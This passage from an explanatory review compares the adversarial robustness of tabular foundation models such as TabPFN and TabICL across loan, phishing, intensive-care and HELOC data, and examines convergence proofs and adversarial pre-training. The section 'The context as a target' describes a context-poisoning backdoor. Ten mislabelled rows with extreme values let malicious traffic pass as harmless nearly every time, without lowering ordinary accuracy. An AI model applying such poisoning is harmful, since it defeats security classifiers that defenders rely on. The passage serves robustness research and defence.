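Based on its accuracy and recall, TabPFNv2 would reject about 247 good borrowers in 1,000 loan applications with 200 defaults after hardening, up from 239 before. On the phishing data, it flags about 6% of legitimate addresses, up from 4%. Hardening does the most harm to TabICL on the intensive-care data, where it wrongly predicts death for about 18% of survivors, up from 16%.

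### Against adversarially trained networks

The next table compares the hardened foundation models with the adversarially trained networks from TabularBench, again under CAA. It adds a fourth dataset, HELOC, which records homeowners' credit histories and whether they paid on time.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care | HELOC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFNv2, AICL | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 | 35.4 |
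| TabICL, AICL | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 | 40.8 |
| TabTransformer | 69.9 | 52.9 | 65.2 | 2.4 |
| RLN | 63.0 | 52.3 | 66.6 | 24.5 |
| VIME | 10.2 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 10.2 |
| STG | 13.4 | 89.8 | 45.1 | 15.1 |
| TabNet | 0 | 91.8 | 58.5 | 100 |

TabNet's row is best ignored because its scores on the first three datasets are as misleading here as in TabularBench, and, according to the group's footnote, it makes the same prediction for every HELOC applicant. STG's low score on loans again comes mostly from how few loans it flags.

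Among the remaining models, the foundation models are the most consistent across datasets. TabICL never drops below 39.6%, while each of the networks falls below 25% on at least one dataset. On phishing, TabICL is arguably the best choice for a defender, because STG scores higher but flags 22% of legitimate addresses, compared with about 6% for TabICL. On loans, TabTransformer and RLN are far more robust. The attack flips about a tenth or less of the defaults they had caught, compared with about a third for the hardened TabPFNv2. But they also refuse more good borrowers, 358 and 311 per 1,000 applications, so some lenders might still prefer TabPFNv2.

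The comparison favours the foundation models in one respect, because AICL used the test attack itself while the networks probably trained on plain PGD rows with a small budget. When AICL uses CAPGD instead of CAA, both foundation models are well behind TabTransformer and RLN on all three original datasets. Training the networks against CAA at a distance of 0.3 would make the comparison fairer.

### What the convergence proof covers

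The group proves that AICL converges, meaning that the changes to the context shrink towards zero and the process settles at a point where the gradient of the robust loss, measured on held-out rows, is zero. The proof needs five assumptions:

- the changes to the context stay within fixed bounds;
- the held-out rows and the test rows come from the same distribution;
- the robust loss is smooth;
- each replacement of a context row lowers the robust loss, on average, by an amount that grows with the size of the change;
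- the steps get smaller over time at a set rate.

The proof rests almost entirely on its fourth assumption, that putting attacked rows into the context makes the model more robust. This is what a defender wants to find out, and the proof assumes it. The group argues that the assumption is plausible because TabPFN's attention links the context rows to the rows being classified. It suggests enforcing the assumption by keeping a replacement only if it lowers the loss on held-out rows, but the published algorithm doesn't include this check.

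The smoothness assumption may also fail. The group observed that TabPFNv2 is sometimes numerically unstable, and acknowledged that the proof then holds only where the gradient behaves well. The step-size assumption fits the algorithm poorly for two reasons. CAPGD begins each attack with a large step, and AICL replaces up to a fifth of the context at once, whereas the proof changes one row at a time.

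Even if all five hold, the result doesn't show how low the loss is when the process settles. Unlike the certificates for boosted trees, it also gives no guarantee for any individual row, so the case for AICL depends on the experiments.

### The context as a target

A defender who relies on the context also has to protect it. Nassiri and colleagues altered 10 of the 2,000 context rows in the CIC-IDS2017 data, setting a few columns to an extreme value and labelling the rows as harmless. Malicious traffic with the same extreme values then passed as harmless 95.9% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL. On N-BaIoT, the attack succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary rows stayed above 99% even with far more altered rows, so a routine accuracy check would miss the attack.

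An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, however, had almost no effect, despite filling a fifth of it with rows close to the opposite class. Nassiri and colleagues tried only one way of choosing rows, on two datasets easy enough that the models are nearly always right, so it is too early to call this kind of attack harmless.

Adversarial training can help against corrupted contexts, at least in simpler models. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that adversarial training made transformers much harder to manipulate through their in-context examples on linear regression tasks, whether applied during pre-training or only in fine-tuning. The attack changes the context rather than the row to be classified, so the result doesn't contradict the Luxembourg group's, but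 it does suggest that fine-tuning is still worth pursuing.

### Robustness from pre-training

Both AICL and fine-tuning must be repeated for each task. A developer could instead train adversarially once, during pre-training, and give every user a model that stays robust with an ordinary, clean context. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) gave the first theoretical support for this approach. It studied a single-layer transformer with simplified (linear) attention, pre-trained on tasks that each have one strong column and many weak ones. After adversarial pre-training, the model could find the strong columns in a new task from clean examples and rely on them.

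Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extended this to deeper models and proved a stronger result. The tasks have two classes with bell-shaped distributions. If the columns are independent, the best classifier under attack gives each column the weight

mean / (variance + τ)

where the mean measures how far the column shifts with the class, and τ is 0 without an attacker and grows with the attack budget.

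Suppose column A averages +1 for defaulters and −1 for repayers, with a variance of 1, and column B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. Without an attacker, the weights are 1 and 10. The average defaulter scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, but an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.51 can lower the score by about 5.1, so the classifier labels the defaulter a repayer. For that budget, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.1. The average defaulter now scores 0.51, and the attacker can lower this by only 0.26. The robust classifier relies much less on column B, which has low noise but is easy for an attacker to shift from one class's average to the other's.

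Kumano proved that a deep enough linear transformer, adversarially pre-trained on many such tasks, learns to compute these weights for a new task from its clean context. The gap between its error and the lowest possible error shrinks roughly as 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of pre-training tasks and N is the number of context rows. With standard pre-training, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited tasks and context, unless the informative columns all have the same variance.

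In this setting, the adversarially pre-trained model is less accurate on unattacked rows than a standard model, however much data it gets. It also needs more context to come within a given margin of the best possible error. A standard model may need only one example, while the number a robust model needs grows with the square root of the number of columns.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on images from classes that the models had not seen in pre-training. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy by more than on Caltech-256, from 77.4% to 67.0%.

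The setting of these results is very different from TabPFN's. Kumano's theoretical tasks all share the same means and variances and differ only by a rotation, whereas a loan table and a hospital table have little in common. The attacks also ignore feature constraints, and a developer would need synthetic tables that come with rules for the training attack to respect them. Despite its name, the Adversarially Pre-trained Transformer isn't a solution. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* explains that "adversarial" refers to a generator that keeps producing harder synthetic datasets, not to attacks on rows.

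Kumano expects that large organisations will have to run the full-scale experiment. Others may be able to run a smaller one, because TabPFNv2's classifier has only about 7 million parameters, compared with 220 million for TabPFN-3.5.
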